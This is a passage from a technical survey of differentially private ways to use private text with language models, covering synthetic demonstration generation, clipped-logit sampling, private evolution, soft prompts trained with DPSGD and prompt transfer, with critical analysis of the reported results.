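Gao and colleagues' AdaDPSyn tries to improve the texts by adding less noise when the prompts produce similar probability distributions for the next token. Tang and colleagues add enough noise for the worst case, in which one note moves a prompt's entire probability to another token. In practice, most of these distributions are close together. Gao and colleagues treated each distribution as a point and measured the radius of a ball that held at least 80% of them. The radius averaged between 0.05 and 0.15 on the five tasks, while a ball that covers every possible distribution needs a radius of √2/2, or about 0.71.

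For each token, AdaDPSyn collects the M distributions as before and then takes these steps:

1. Estimate the radius r that covers 80% of the distributions, with noise in the estimate.
2. Compute a first average with noise for the worst case.
3. Count how many distributions lie near this average, within r plus a margin for the noise. Add noise to the count, and stop here if the result is below 55% of M.
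4. Otherwise, pull every distribution outside that distance back to the edge of the ball, and compute a new average with noise scaled to the smaller ball.
5. Append the token with the highest average.

Some settings repeat steps 3 and 4 once. If the final ball has radius R, one note can change the sum of the distributions by at most 2R, so the noise on each total needs a standard deviation of only 2Rσ₁, where σ₁ is the noise level for a sensitivity of 1. An unusual distribution, perhaps from the prompt with the beekeeper's note, doesn't increase the noise, because step 4 pulls it into the ball. The radius estimate and the count also use part of the privacy budget.

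The table shows the two methods' accuracy, in percent, with four demonstrations in Gao and colleagues' tests. GPT-4o mini answered the TREC questions, and Llama-2-7B did everything else.

| Task | Self-written | Tang, ε = 1 | AdaDPSyn, ε = 1 | Tang, ε = 8 | AdaDPSyn, ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 61.4 | 60.7 | 65.4 | 63.2 | 65.9 | 65.9 |
| DBPedia | 63.9 | 64.7 | 66.8 | 65.3 | 67.7 | 69.1 |
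| TREC | 59.4 | 62.5 | 69.3 | 66.5 | 72.1 | 72.3 |
| Film genres | 13.6 | 31.2 | 37.6 | 36.1 | 38.3 | 43.2 |
| Film directors | 52.3 | 72.9 | 73.4 | 75.2 | 75.3 | 79.3 |

AdaDPSyn scored higher in every comparison, by 0.5 to 6.8 points at ε = 1. The largest gain, on TREC, is also the least certain, because accuracy there varied between runs with a standard deviation of 7 to 9 points. On AGNews, AdaDPSyn beat self-written demonstrations by 4 points at ε = 1, while the older method did not beat them. The extra steps added only a few milliseconds to the 173 seconds needed to write one AGNews demonstration.

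Under the printed settings, it is hard to explain these gains by the measured agreement. A radius of 0.05 to 0.15 would allow 5 to 14 times less noise, but the software has to find that radius privately. With the ten prompts used on AGNews at ε = 1, the score in the radius search can't exceed 8 and its noise has a standard deviation of 20, so the resulting radius is close to random. The margin of about 0.17 in step 3 also prevents the ball from shrinking to the measured radius of 0.06. More prompts would reduce both problems.

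The two methods' texts differ more than their scores. At ε = 4 on DBPedia, AdaDPSyn produced mostly fluent paragraphs, such as a biography of an invented politician. The older method's texts were often gibberish, and one about an athlete begins "Olympic compettessor are". This comparison used ten prompts per token, whereas Tang and colleagues got readable texts on this dataset with 40. Even so, the older method's demonstrations scored 64.9%, compared with 67.1% for AdaDPSyn's. Much of a demonstration's value for this task evidently comes from its format and label. The choice of model mattered far more than the text. When GPT-4o mini answered the queries with the same demonstrations, the scores were 91.4% and 93.1%.

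Gao and colleagues also tested how small ε could get before the method stopped working. On film genres, accuracy stayed at 37% to 38% from ε = 8 down to ε = 1, then fell to 30.6% at ε = 0.5 and 23.8% at ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.2 it was 13.8%, no better than with self-written demonstrations. By then, the texts no longer mentioned their genre, so they didn't show the model what to extract.

Neither method protects the label, so it has to come from outside the private data. A clinic can use its public list of departments, but a film's genre can be any phrase, so there may be no public list to draw from. Gao and colleagues' algorithm picks labels independently of the private data. However, their ten sample texts at ε = 1 have the same labels, in the same order, as the first ten private questions they print, including "raunchy comedy". They may have chosen the private questions to match the samples.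 If the labels did come from private records, the ε values don't cover them, and in a medical dataset a rare diagnosis used as a label could identify a patient.

### Keeping the same examples for the whole text

Tang and colleagues say the main weakness of their algorithm is that it draws new examples for every token. Keeping the same examples for a whole text would be more natural, but the method would then lose amplification between tokens and need much more noise. The new draws also slow generation. A model can normally store its computation for a prompt and process only the newest token at each step, but it has to process a prompt with new examples from the start. With 40 prompts of 170 tokens each, writing a 100-token demonstration means processing about 880,000 tokens, compared with about 11,000 if the prompts stayed the same.

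Bhusal, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models*, keep the same examples and limit each one's influence in a different way. Their method works with logits instead of probabilities:

1. Choose s private examples, write one prompt for each, and keep these prompts for the whole text.
2. For each new token, get the logits from every private prompt and from one public prompt that contains only the instruction and the label.
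3. Shift each set of logits so that its highest value is c, and raise any value below −c to −c.
4. Average the private logits, then average the result with the public logits.
5. Draw the next token at random with probability proportional to exp(ẑ/τ), where ẑ is the token's blended logit and τ is the temperature, which makes the choice more random as it rises.

The last step is the exponential mechanism, so the method needs no added noise. Adding or removing one private example changes a blended logit by at most c/(2s), which gives ε′ = c/(sτ) for each token. For a text of up to T tokens, the stated total is

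ε = c√(2T ln(1/δ)) / (sτ).

This formula omits the second term of advanced composition, which adds about 5% at ε = 1 and T = 100. It also uses the add-or-remove convention, and ε would double under the replace-one convention.

Blending in the public logits favours tokens that suit both the private examples and ordinary usage, and adds no privacy loss. It also halves the weight of the private examples, so the privacy loss is the same as when using the private logits alone at twice the temperature.

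A higher temperature would lower ε, but it soon ruins the text. Bhusal and colleagues set c = 10 and used Gemma 1.1 2B, a small open model with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. Suppose all the prompts agree on one token and every other token is at the minimum of −10. At τ = 2.1, the other tokens together are about 19 times as likely as the agreed one. At τ = 1.05, their combined probability is about 0.1%. The temperature therefore has to stay near 1, and privacy has to come from using many prompts. For 100 tokens at ε = 1 and δ = 1/30,000, the formula requires about 430 prompts, compared with 10 to 80 in Tang and colleagues' tests. If each prompt has 100 tokens, the model processes about 86,000 tokens, still a tenth of the earlier figure. Bhusal and colleagues argue that their method is faster but report no timings.

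They also ran Tang and colleagues' method on the same Gemma model. The table gives accuracy in percent with four demonstrations.

| Task | Zero-shot | Tang, ε = 1 | Fixed examples, ε = 1 | Real examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 24.8 | 74.9 | 79.5 | 75.3 |
| DBPedia | 12.0 | 80.9 | 76.8 | 73.6 |
| TREC | 28.4 | 36.7 | 63.0 | 34.9 |
| Film genres | 29.6 | 34.1 | 47.2 | 56.0 |
| Film directors | 28.8 | 78.7 | 79.9 | 83.1 |

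The new method gained 26 points on TREC and 13 on film genres, made smaller gains on AGNews and film directors, and lost 4 points on DBPedia. On film directors, a method that Amin and colleagues designed to generate whole datasets scored 84.5%, higher than both.

The TREC result is hard to attribute to the private data, because real private questions scored only 34.9%. The public prompt supplies half of every blended logit, so most of the gain may come from the typical questions the model would generate without private data. Bhusal and colleagues compare their method with zero-shot prompting, which on AGNews was no better than guessing among four labels. They do not compare it with demonstrations written from the public prompt alone, which would need no private data and only one prompt per token instead of several hundred.

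## Larger sets of synthetic examples

Tests with GPT-3 in 2023 needed only four demonstrations, but newer models can read prompts with dozens or hundreds. A large stock of synthetic examples also lets a clinic pick the ones closest to each new query. This search causes no additional privacy loss, whereas each real example could be used only once in the tests by Koskela and colleagues. In *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024) increased the number of private synthetic examples from fewer than ten to thousands.

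### Sampling as the source of privacy

Like the later method by Bhusal and colleagues, this method uses the model's random sampling of the next token as the exponential mechanism.

To write one synthetic note, the software takes a batch of s private notes and runs one prompt for each. For every token, it clips the logits to the range from −c to c, averages them over the batch and samples at temperature τ.

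Adding or removing one note changes each averaged logit by at most c/s. The chosen token's weight then changes by a factor of at most e^(c/(sτ)), and so does the sum of all the weights. The cost per token is therefore at most

ε = 2c/(sτ).

Amin and colleagues got good results with c = 10, s = 250 and τ = 2, which gives ε = 0.04 per token. For a whole text they use zero-concentrated differential privacy, a form of Rényi accounting that tracks the loss as a single number ρ. Each token adds

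ρ = ½ · (c/(sτ))² = 0.0002,

so a 100-token example costs ρ = 0.02. The conversion ε = ρ + √(4ρ ln(1/δ)) turns this into ε ≈ 1.07 at δ = 10⁻⁶, and a tighter conversion in the same paper gives about 0.90. Doubling either the batch size or the temperature cuts ρ to a quarter.

However, as with Bhusal and colleagues' method, a temperature near 2 is too high for Gemma's large vocabulary. Even if the model gave the right next token a probability of 1 under all 250 prompts, the algorithm as printed would pick a wrong token almost 12 times as often as the right one. The reported results are far too good for that, so the experiments must have limited the choice of tokens in some way that the pseudocode omits.

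This affects the paper's comparison with Gaussian noise, which Tang and colleagues use. Amin and colleagues calculate that Gaussian noise at the same level of privacy would corrupt at least 15% of tokens, but they assume a choice among the whole vocabulary, where their own sampler would do worse. With a list of 100 likely tokens, their clipped-logit sampling would still do better than Gaussian noise, but by a smaller margin. In this example, it would pick a wrong token about 0.4% of the time, compared with up to 2% for Gaussian noise.

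### Why a second example can be free

Each note belongs to one batch, and the model generates each text from a single batch, so the ε for the whole collection is the ε for one batch. This rule, called parallel composition, also let Tang and colleagues generate four demonstrations with different labels at the same ε as one.

A clinic with 8,000 notes could form 32 batches of 250 and generate one synthetic note of 100 tokens from each, for a total ε of about 1. With the same batch size, the 120,000 training articles in AGNews would yield 480 synthetic articles. It is also possible to generate several texts from one batch, but their privacy losses add up because they use the same notes.

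The proof holds only if each note's batch depends on that note alone, for example through a hash (a number computed from the note's text). If the clinic instead shuffled its notes and cut the list into batches of exactly 250, removing one note could move others into different batches. Amin and colleagues used shuffled, fixed-size batches in their experiments, so the proof doesn't quite cover the runs they report. They also set δ to 1/n, which is too loose.

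### Tokens the public model can predict

After "Patient collapsed after a wasp", a model needs no private notes to suggest "sting". The sparse vector technique, a method from 2009 for answering many yes-or-no questions while paying only for the rare answers, lets the software use such tokens without charge:

1. Add Laplace noise of scale σ to a threshold θ.
2. For the next token, measure the distance between the average private distribution and the distribution from a public prompt, and add Laplace noise of scale 2σ.
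3. If the noisy distance is below the noisy threshold, draw the token from the public prompt.
4. Otherwise, draw it from the private batch by clipped-logit sampling, and set a new noisy threshold.

If a batch draws r private tokens, its total cost is

ρ = r · [½ · (c/(sτ))² + 2/(sσ)²].

The formula doesn't include the number of public tokens, but its second term increases the privacy loss from each private token. With batches of 250 and the settings above, σ = 0.4 doubles that loss, so the technique reduces total privacy loss only if more than half the tokens are public. The check is also unreliable at this σ, because its noise has a standard deviation of about 1.3 while the distance can only range from 0 to 2.

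The sparse vector technique works best on text with a rigid format. Amin and colleagues generated film records in JSON, a data format full of brackets and field names that a model can predict without private data. At ε = 1 and τ = 2, the technique produced 893 records, of which 96% were valid JSON, compared with 94 records, 81% of them valid, from plain sampling.

### Sixty-four demonstrations instead of four

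The table gives accuracy in percent for GPT-3 babbage-002, a later version of Babbage. Gemma 1.1 2B wrote the synthetic examples at ε = 1.

| Demonstrations | AGNews | Film genres |
|---|---|---|
| 4 real | 75.3 | 56.0 |
| 4 synthetic | 75.9 | 47.1 |
| 64 real | 84.7 | 56.4 |
| 64 synthetic | 78.7 | 51.6 |

Amin and colleagues' claim that 64 synthetic examples beat four real ones holds on AGNews but not on film genres. Increasing the number of synthetic examples from four to 64 helped most on DBPedia, where four examples can't cover all 14 topics. With Gemma 2 2B as the generator, accuracy on DBPedia rose from 75.7% to 91.2%. Using a generator more than ten times as large added less than a percentage point.

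The comparison again omits examples that the model writes without private data. Sixty-four such examples would also cover every DBPedia topic, so much of the gain may come from the number of demonstrations.

### Batches of similar notes

If half the prompts in a batch contain sting reactions and half contain food allergies, averaging across them may produce a synthetic note that describes neither well. In *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference*, Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues (2025) therefore group similar texts before forming batches.

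Finding the groups privately was difficult. One private clustering algorithm, set to produce 500 clusters, produced fewer than ten because embeddings have many dimensions and each one needs noise. The researchers therefore took 1,000 cluster centres from the public DBPedia dataset and assigned each private text to the nearest centre. They then counted the texts in each cluster and added noise to the counts, which used ε = 0.1 of the privacy budget. For AGNews, they kept the 60 largest clusters and reassigned the texts among them.

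The second change replaces the average logit with the median. Suppose five prompts give "sting" the logits 9.8, 9.9, 10, 10 and 10. Removing one prompt moves the median by at most 0.05, while the guarantee for the average has to allow for a change of c/s = 2. When similar notes lead to similar predictions, the median barely depends on any one note.

The next table shows results on AGNews. MAUVE measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely one collection of texts resembles another. Accuracy is the percentage of real articles that a small BERT classifier labels correctly after training on the texts.

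| Method | ε | MAUVE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 method | 10 | 0.156 | 70.4 |
| New prompt and base model | 10 | 0.633 | 85.1 |
| The same, with clusters | 10 | 0.692 | 85.5 |
| The same, with clusters and medians | 2.5, after the fact | 0.713 | 86.8 |
| Real articles | none | 0.872 | 93.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the changes in the second row, which do not affect privacy. The researchers put two examples in each prompt instead of one and used a version of Gemma 2 2B without instruction tuning. Clustering improved MAUVE on all three datasets in the study but had little effect on accuracy.

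The ε of 2.5 in the fourth row isn't comparable with the 10 above it, because the median has no useful worst-case guarantee. If half the logits are −10 and half are 10, one more note can move the median from 0 to 10. The stated ε therefore depends on the private texts, with the same drawbacks as in PromptPATE, and also on the text the model generated.

### Clipping only what the private notes change

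Most of a logit reflects grammar and general knowledge, which the model has without seeing any private text. *InvisibleInk*, a method by Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, clips only the difference that a private text makes. If φ_pub is the logit from a public prompt and φ_i the logit with private text i, the combined logit is

φ̄ = φ_pub + (1/B) Σ clip_C(φ_i − φ_pub),

where B is the batch size and C the clipping limit. Over 95% of the differences lie within about 1 of zero, whereas ordinary logits need a limit of about 8 to avoid distortion. The cost of a text with up to T tokens is

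ρ = T · C²/(2B²τ²),

so a limit eight times smaller allows a batch eight times smaller at the same ε. For a clinic with 8,000 notes, that means eight times as many synthetic notes as well as less computation. The guarantee compares the dataset with one in which an empty text replaces one private text, which is close to the add-or-remove convention.

InvisibleInk also leaves out unlikely tokens. It keeps the k tokens that score highest on the public prompt, typically 100, and any others that score within 2C/B of the lowest of these. This usually adds about ten tokens and causes no additional privacy loss, because it uses only public logits. In one test at ε = 10, sampling from this shorter list raised MAUVE from 0.65 to 0.72 for TinyLlama, a small open model, and from 0.62 to 0.76 for a Llama model with a vocabulary four times as large.

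Vinod and colleagues generated 1,000 hospital discharge summaries of up to 500 tokens with TinyLlama. The table gives MAUVE scores at δ = 10⁻⁶.

| Method and batch size | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvisibleInk, 7 | 0.669 | 0.703 | 0.720 |
| InvisibleInk, 31 | 0.692 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| 2024 method, 127 | no text | 0.695 | 0.701 |

The 2024 method produced no text at ε = 1 because the noisy comparisons with the public prompt used up the whole privacy budget. This problem comes from using the sparse vector step with small batches, and clipped-logit sampling without that step would have produced some text.

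Summaries written with no private text scored 0.686, which makes InvisibleInk's efficiency look less impressive. At ε = 1 with seven private texts, InvisibleInk scored slightly worse than that because its output came almost entirely from the public model. For 500 tokens at τ = 1, the formula sets C to about 0.06 at this budget, so even if all seven texts make a word more likely, they can raise its weight by only about 6%. At ε = 10 with 31 texts, C is about 2.3 and the private texts have a real influence.

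### Evolving candidates or training a generator

Both approaches so far need the model's logits. Private evolution needs only finished text. In Aug-PE, the main version for language, the clinic would take these steps:

1. Ask the model for a set of candidate notes, using a public instruction.
2. Convert the candidates and the private notes to embeddings, and let each private note vote for the nearest candidate.
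3. Add noise to the vote counts and keep the candidates that score highest.
4. Ask the model to paraphrase these into new candidates, and repeat from step 2.

Each private note changes one count by 1 in every round, however long the texts are. By the conversion used above, ten rounds at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ need noise of about 17 votes. With 8,000 private notes and 100 candidates, the average candidate gets 80 votes and the popular ones stand out from the noise, but with 1,000 candidates the average drops to 8 and which ones survive depends largely on the noise.

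Aug-PE's weakness is that the model has to produce suitable text without seeing any of the private examples. Vinod and colleagues found that it did worse than InvisibleInk on discharge summaries at every setting they tested. But it was competitive on Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, probably because models' training data includes many reviews.

The other option is to fine-tune a generator on the private notes with DPSGD, which limits each note's effect on the model's weights and masks it with noise. All the privacy loss occurs during training, so the clinic can then generate any number of notes without adding to it. Ponomareva and colleagues judge that this gives the best text when there is enough private data and computing power. They present private evolution and generation from prompts as alternatives that avoid computationally demanding changes to the model.

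Which method works better depends on the amount of private data. With the full AGNews dataset, Amin and colleagues found that the best fine-tuned generators produced better training data for a classifier than their own method did. With only 1,024 articles, their method did better. At ε = 1, 16 of its demonstrations gave 80.1% accuracy, compared with 68.1% for demonstrations from a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters. Privacy has to hold for every text a fine-tuned model could generate, but only for the few texts that a batch of prompts produces. A clinic that wants 50 demonstrations from a few thousand notes should start with prompts if it can get logits, and with private evolution if it can't. A hospital group with a million notes and its own hardware has a good case for fine-tuning.

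### Contrary evidence from SynBench

Most of these results come from news, reviews and encyclopedia extracts, which are well represented in models' training data. In *SYNBENCH*, Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) tested generators on nine medical, financial and legal datasets. They also re-implemented the 2024 clipped-logit sampling method and tried to reproduce PsyTAR, a set of about 5,000 online posts by patients about antidepressant side effects.

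At τ = 1.5, the lowest temperature they took from the paper, no combination of the published noise and threshold settings gave coherent text, so they had to lower the temperature to 0.5. The public prompt then supplied only about 10% of the tokens, and the privacy budget ran out long before they had a dataset of the original size. They concluded that generation from prompts suits only datasets much smaller than the original.

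The failure at τ = 1.5 is expected from the pseudocode. With c = 10 and the 128,000-token vocabulary of the Llama 3 models that SynBench mostly uses, at least one token in six would be random. Sampling only from a list of likely tokens, as InvisibleInk does, might have fixed this without lowering the temperature so far, but SynBench did not test InvisibleInk.

The conclusion about size is better supported. Cutting the temperature from 2 to 0.5 means each private token uses 16 times as much ρ. With c = 10, batches of 250 and a fairly loose ε of 4, each batch could produce about 85 tokens, or four to five posts of average length. Twenty batches would yield roughly 90 posts from 5,000, which is too few to replace the dataset but enough for a prompt with 64 demonstrations.

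The alternatives also did poorly when Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on the synthetic texts and scored them by F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100. On PsyTAR at ε = 4, one classifier scored 58.0 with texts from Aug-PE and 40.4 with texts from a fine-tuned generator. Always guessing the most common label scored 41.8, and training on real posts scored 79.5. On a set of long financial news articles, fine-tuning scored 66.4 and Aug-PE scored 48.5. No method scored highest on every dataset, and on a set of refugee law cases none did significantly better than guessing the most common label. The largest dataset had only about 10,000 records, so these tests provide little evidence of how well fine-tuning works with plentiful data.

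Aug-PE's success on PsyTAR may be partly due to the model's training data, since an estimated 9.5% of the posts appear in public web data of the kind used to train Llama. Across the datasets, more overlap was associated with higher MAUVE scores. Sun and colleagues found a much smaller effect in a controlled experiment, in which they fine-tuned OLMo-2, a model whose training data is public, on sentences from cancer research. Using sentences that were already in its training data, instead of ones that weren't, closed only another 1.3 to 3.4% of the gap between random guessing and real data.

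### A synthetic collection for retrieval

A system that looks up notes to answer questions needs more than typical examples, because each question concerns a particular topic. Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, build a synthetic collection that keeps topics apart without relying on public cluster centres:

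1. A model picks K keywords from each document, and the software adds noise to the total count for each word.
2. The R most frequent keywords each define a cluster. A document can join up to L clusters whose keyword it contains, starting with the rarest.
3. The software computes a noisy average embedding for each cluster and drops documents that are far from it.
4. The model rephrases each cluster's documents into one synthetic text by clipped-logit sampling.
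5. A model discards texts that look useless for the task, which is post-processing.

The total cost is

ρ = K/(2σ_h²) + L · [ε_θ²/8 + 1/(2σ_μ²) + (T/2) · (c/τ)²],

where σ_h is the noise in the keyword counts, σ_μ the noise in the average embeddings, and ε_θ the budget for choosing the cut-off distance. The batch size is missing from the last term because the method adds up the logits instead of averaging them, so the temperature has to be much higher. R doesn't appear either. Five hundred clusters cost no more than fifty, since each document can influence at most L of them.

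The method is weakest on small clusters. When only a few notes share a keyword, the sampler has too little agreement to work with and produces nearly random text, which is why step 5 is needed. Mori and colleagues report better answers than earlier private retrieval systems in most of their tests on three datasets, with a fixed privacy budget for any number of questions. However, a clinic would have to use more privacy budget whenever it rebuilt the collection to include new notes, because each rebuild uses the old notes again.

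## Soft prompts trained with noisy gradients

A language model converts each token into a vector, called an embedding, before processing it. A soft prompt is a set of such vectors produced directly by training rather than from text. The clinic could start with ten random vectors, place them before each private note, and adjust their numbers until the model predicts the right department as often as possible, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The trained vectors can encode information from thousands of notes, but they don't correspond to words, so nobody can read them, check them for names or paste them into a text box.

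Soft prompts are also small. RoBERTa-base, a language model from 2019, uses 768 numbers per token, so a prompt of ten vectors takes up about 30 kilobytes, compared with about 500 megabytes for a fine-tuned copy of the model. Prefix tuning, a larger variant, adds trainable vectors at every layer as well as at the input.

The vectors aren't private just because people can't read them. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) attacked prefixes trained without noise for Pythia 1B, a small open model. The attacker had a comparison model trained on other records from the same dataset. The attack's AUC was 1.00, which is almost perfect, on all six datasets.

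### How PromptDPSGD works

PromptDPSGD, the other method in the 2023 paper by Duan and colleagues, trains the vectors with DPSGD, a private form of gradient descent that Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. A gradient is a list with one number for each trainable number, giving the direction in which the model's error on an example rises fastest. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples and takes a small step in the opposite direction. PromptDPSGD repeats these steps:

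1. Draw a random batch, including each private example independently with probability q.
2. For each example i in the batch, compute the gradient g_i of the error with respect to the prompt vectors P only.
3. If g_i is longer than a limit c, shorten it to length c.
4. Add up the shortened gradients and add Gaussian noise to every number in the sum.
5. Divide by the batch size B, multiply by the learning rate η, and subtract the result from P.

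As a formula, the update is

P_new = P − (η/B) · [Σ g_i / max(1, ‖g_i‖/c) + N(0, σ²c²I)],

where σ sets the amount of noise relative to the clipping limit. Adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most c, however unusual the example is. The printed algorithm divides by the actual size of the random batch, which itself depends on the private data. Standard software avoids this small leak by dividing by the expected size.

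In this example of one update, the prompt has only two numbers, P = (0.50, −0.20), and the batch has three notes, with c = 1, σ = 0.7 and η = 0.1. The beekeeper's note is unusual, and its gradient, (3, 4), has length 5, so clipping shortens it to (0.6, 0.8). The other two gradients, (0.3, 0.4) and (0.6, −0.2), are shorter than 1 and stay as they are. The three gradients now sum to (1.5, 1.0). If the noise is (−0.6, 0.5), the noisy sum is (0.9, 1.5). Dividing by 3 and multiplying by 0.1 gives a step of (0.03, 0.05), and subtracting this from P gives the new prompt, (0.47, −0.25).

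With three notes, the noise in this update is more than 40% as long as the sum it is added to. With 900 notes whose gradients point in mostly the same direction, the sum could reach a length of several hundred while the noise on each number stayed at 0.7. Clipping also has a drawback, because the notes that the model handles worst tend to have the longest gradients and so lose the most influence.

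Every update is a new release from the private data, so the privacy losses add up over training. The σ needed is roughly proportional to q√(T ln(1/δ))/ε, where T is the number of updates, and software computes the exact value. (The theorem in Duan and colleagues' paper multiplies this by c, but the algorithm already scales the noise by c, so with c = 0.1 the theorem would give a tenth of the noise needed.) If the clinic trained on its 8,000 notes for 400 updates with about 400 notes in each batch, it would need σ ≈ 3.8 for ε = 1 and σ ≈ 0.9 for ε = 8, at δ = 10⁻⁵. It could then use the prompt for any number of queries.

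### Results on RoBERTa

Duan and colleagues tested PromptDPSGD on four standard tasks. In SST-2, the model judges whether a film review is positive, in QNLI whether a sentence answers a question, and in QQP whether two questions mean the same thing. In MNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives RoBERTa-base's accuracy in percent at ε = 8, with non-private accuracy in brackets. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training small matrices added inside it, about 1.2 million numbers here, while full fine-tuning trains all 125 million weights.

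| Task | Soft prompt | Prefix | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.3 (95.6) | 92.0 (96.3) | 93.0 (96.6) | 85.9 (96.4) |
| QNLI | 84.1 (89.5) | 87.2 (94.8) | 88.6 (94.7) | 84.8 (94.7) |
| QQP | 81.5 (86.6) | 82.6 (91.4) | 86.3 (92.2) | 86.2 (92.2) |
| MNLI | 75.2 (82.5) | 80.6 (90.3) | 82.9 (90.2) | 83.3 (90.2) |

Private soft prompts came close to private LoRA on SST-2 and fell well behind it on MNLI. The reported accuracy for full fine-tuning on SST-2, which private soft prompts appear to beat, can't be right. The paper's appendix gives full fine-tuning 91.9% at ε = 3, six points higher, and a stricter privacy guarantee shouldn't raise accuracy that much. The appendix also lists 93.2% instead of 95.6% for the non-private soft prompt on SST-2, which would reduce the accuracy lost to privacy from 3.3 points to about one.

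RoBERTa can't follow written instructions as current models do, so these results are mainly of historical interest. They still help in judging the common argument that soft prompts suit noisy training because they have fewer parameters to train.

### Does a small prompt help under noise?

DPSGD adds noise to every trainable number, so the total length of the noise grows with the square root of their count. The private SST-2 run used nine prompt vectors and batches of 900. It probably also trained a final classification layer, because the 2,306 trainable numbers that Duan and colleagues cite for SST-2 exactly match one 768-number prompt vector plus a two-label layer of 1,538. With that layer, the nine-vector run would have trained 8,450 numbers.

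At ε = 8, this run needs σ of about 0.7, which makes the noise about 64 times as long as the clipping limit c. The sum of 900 clipped gradients can be up to 900 times as long as c. With the same settings, the noise would be about 770 times as long as c for LoRA's 1.2 million numbers. For all 125 million weights, it would be about 7,800 times as long as c, far longer than the gradient sum can be.

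On MNLI, privacy lowered accuracy by 7.3 points for soft prompts, 7.3 for LoRA and 6.9 for full fine-tuning, even though full fine-tuning adds noise to far more parameters. The likely reason is that the useful gradients of a pretrained model lie in relatively few directions, and most of the noise falls in directions that hardly affect the answers. Small prompts save storage and computation, but these results don't show that they lose less accuracy to noise.

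Soft prompts' limited capacity lowers their accuracy. Even without privacy, the soft prompt scored 82.5% on MNLI, compared with 90.2% for full fine-tuning, so limited capacity explains about half of the 15-point gap between the private soft prompt (75.2%) and non-private full fine-tuning. A larger model hardly helped. With RoBERTa-large at ε = 8, the soft prompt scored 76.1%, while the prefix scored 86.4% and full fine-tuning 86.3%.

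### Longer answers

Hanke and colleagues extended PromptDPSGD to text generation, mainly by training many more parameters. Two extra layers, called a prefix projection, produce the prefix vectors during training, which raises the number of trainable parameters from about 0.1% of the model's size to about 10%. The method also worked better with a higher learning rate, 0.001 to 0.003, compared with 0.0008 for LoRA. The prefixes stayed short, with 5 positions for the film questions, 10 for chat summaries and 25 for document questions.

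The next table compares the methods on Pythia 1B at ε = 8. The first two rows are ROUGE-1 scores and the others are accuracy in percent.

| Task | Private prefix | Private LoRA | Private full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum summaries | 41.2 | 42.3 | 42.5 |
| Document questions | 57.3 | 64.2 | 70.2 |
| Film directors | 89.8 | 90.2 | 92.2 |
| Film genres | 69.1 | 68.8 | 71.6 |

The prefix nearly matched LoRA on everything except the document questions. It scored 46.1 on SAMSum with BART-Large, a 355-million-parameter model already trained to summarize news. Wu and colleagues' private keywords scored 41.2 with the far larger GPT-3 Davinci, so training a small model for the right kind of task can make up for its size.

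Prefixes are hard to train, though. For classification with RoBERTa-large, Hanke and colleagues needed 50 trials of 100 passes each through the data to find good settings, and the private prefix still averaged only 54.5% on TREC, compared with 93.9% for private LoRA. On MPQA, a set of short phrases to label as positive or negative, no setting worked and accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. The stated ε = 8 covers one training run, so a clinic would have to include the search in its privacy budget if it ran the 50 trials on its notes, or else choose the settings on public data.

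Du, Liu and Cao (2025), in *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, advise against private prefix tuning. On GPT-2 models, noise damaged predictions far more with prefix tuning than with LoRA or full fine-tuning, and the damage was worse in the larger model. They suggest that noise does more harm when it is added to a few important parameters. But P-tuning, which trains vectors only at the input, held up much better in the same tests, so the number of trainable parameters can't fully explain the damage. The good results on Pythia suggest that the settings matter at least as much.

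Methods trained with the same ε can also differ in how vulnerable they are to real attacks. At ε = 8, the attack by Marek and colleagues had an average AUC of 0.90 against prefixes and 0.71 against LoRA when the private data resembled the model's original training data. When the resemblance was weaker, the two were about equal, at 0.63 and 0.64. The prefix in these tests was large, with 130 million trainable parameters compared with LoRA's one million.

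### Moving a prompt to a hosted model

Computing gradients requires the model and the private notes to be in the same place. A company that sells access to a large model won't usually hand it over, and the clinic doesn't want to hand over its notes. Training the prompt on a different model doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the vectors only work well with the model that produced them. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs*, propose a workaround called POST:

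1. The host trains a small model to imitate its large one, a process called distillation, and gives the small model to the clinic.
2. The clinic trains a soft prompt of 100 vectors on the small model with PromptDPSGD and sends the vectors to the host.
3. The host trains a new prompt for the large model, using public texts and the clinic's prompt as a guide.

In the main test, the host's model was Llama-2-7B, with 32 layers and 6.7 billion parameters. Its small version had two layers and 667 million parameters. For the last step, let T and S be the outputs of the large and small models, p_t and p_s their prompts, and x a public text. The host minimizes (1 − α)L₁ + αL₂, where

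L₁ = Σ KL(T(p_t, x), S(p_s, x)) and

L₂ = Σ KL(T(p_t, x) − T(x), S(p_s, x) − S(x)).

KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. L₁ makes the large model copy the small model's answers. L₂ makes it copy the change the prompt caused in those answers, which is more useful when the small model is poor at the task. Differences between probabilities can be negative, so L₂ only makes sense if the method subtracts logits and then converts the result to probabilities.

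The transfer is post-processing, so it causes no further privacy loss. The guarantee also limits what the host can learn about the notes, whereas in a hosted noisy vote the host sees the notes themselves. The host still sees every new query.

The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama-2-7B at ε = 8. The "tweets" task has three sentiment labels, and AriseTV is a set of news texts with six topics. The POST columns give accuracy with the better and the worse of two public datasets.

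| Private data | Large model, zero-shot | Small model with its prompt | Small model's prompt used directly on large model | POST, better | POST, worse | Prompt trained on large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 78.7 | 71.0 | 53.6 | 89.9 | 87.5 | 90.6 |
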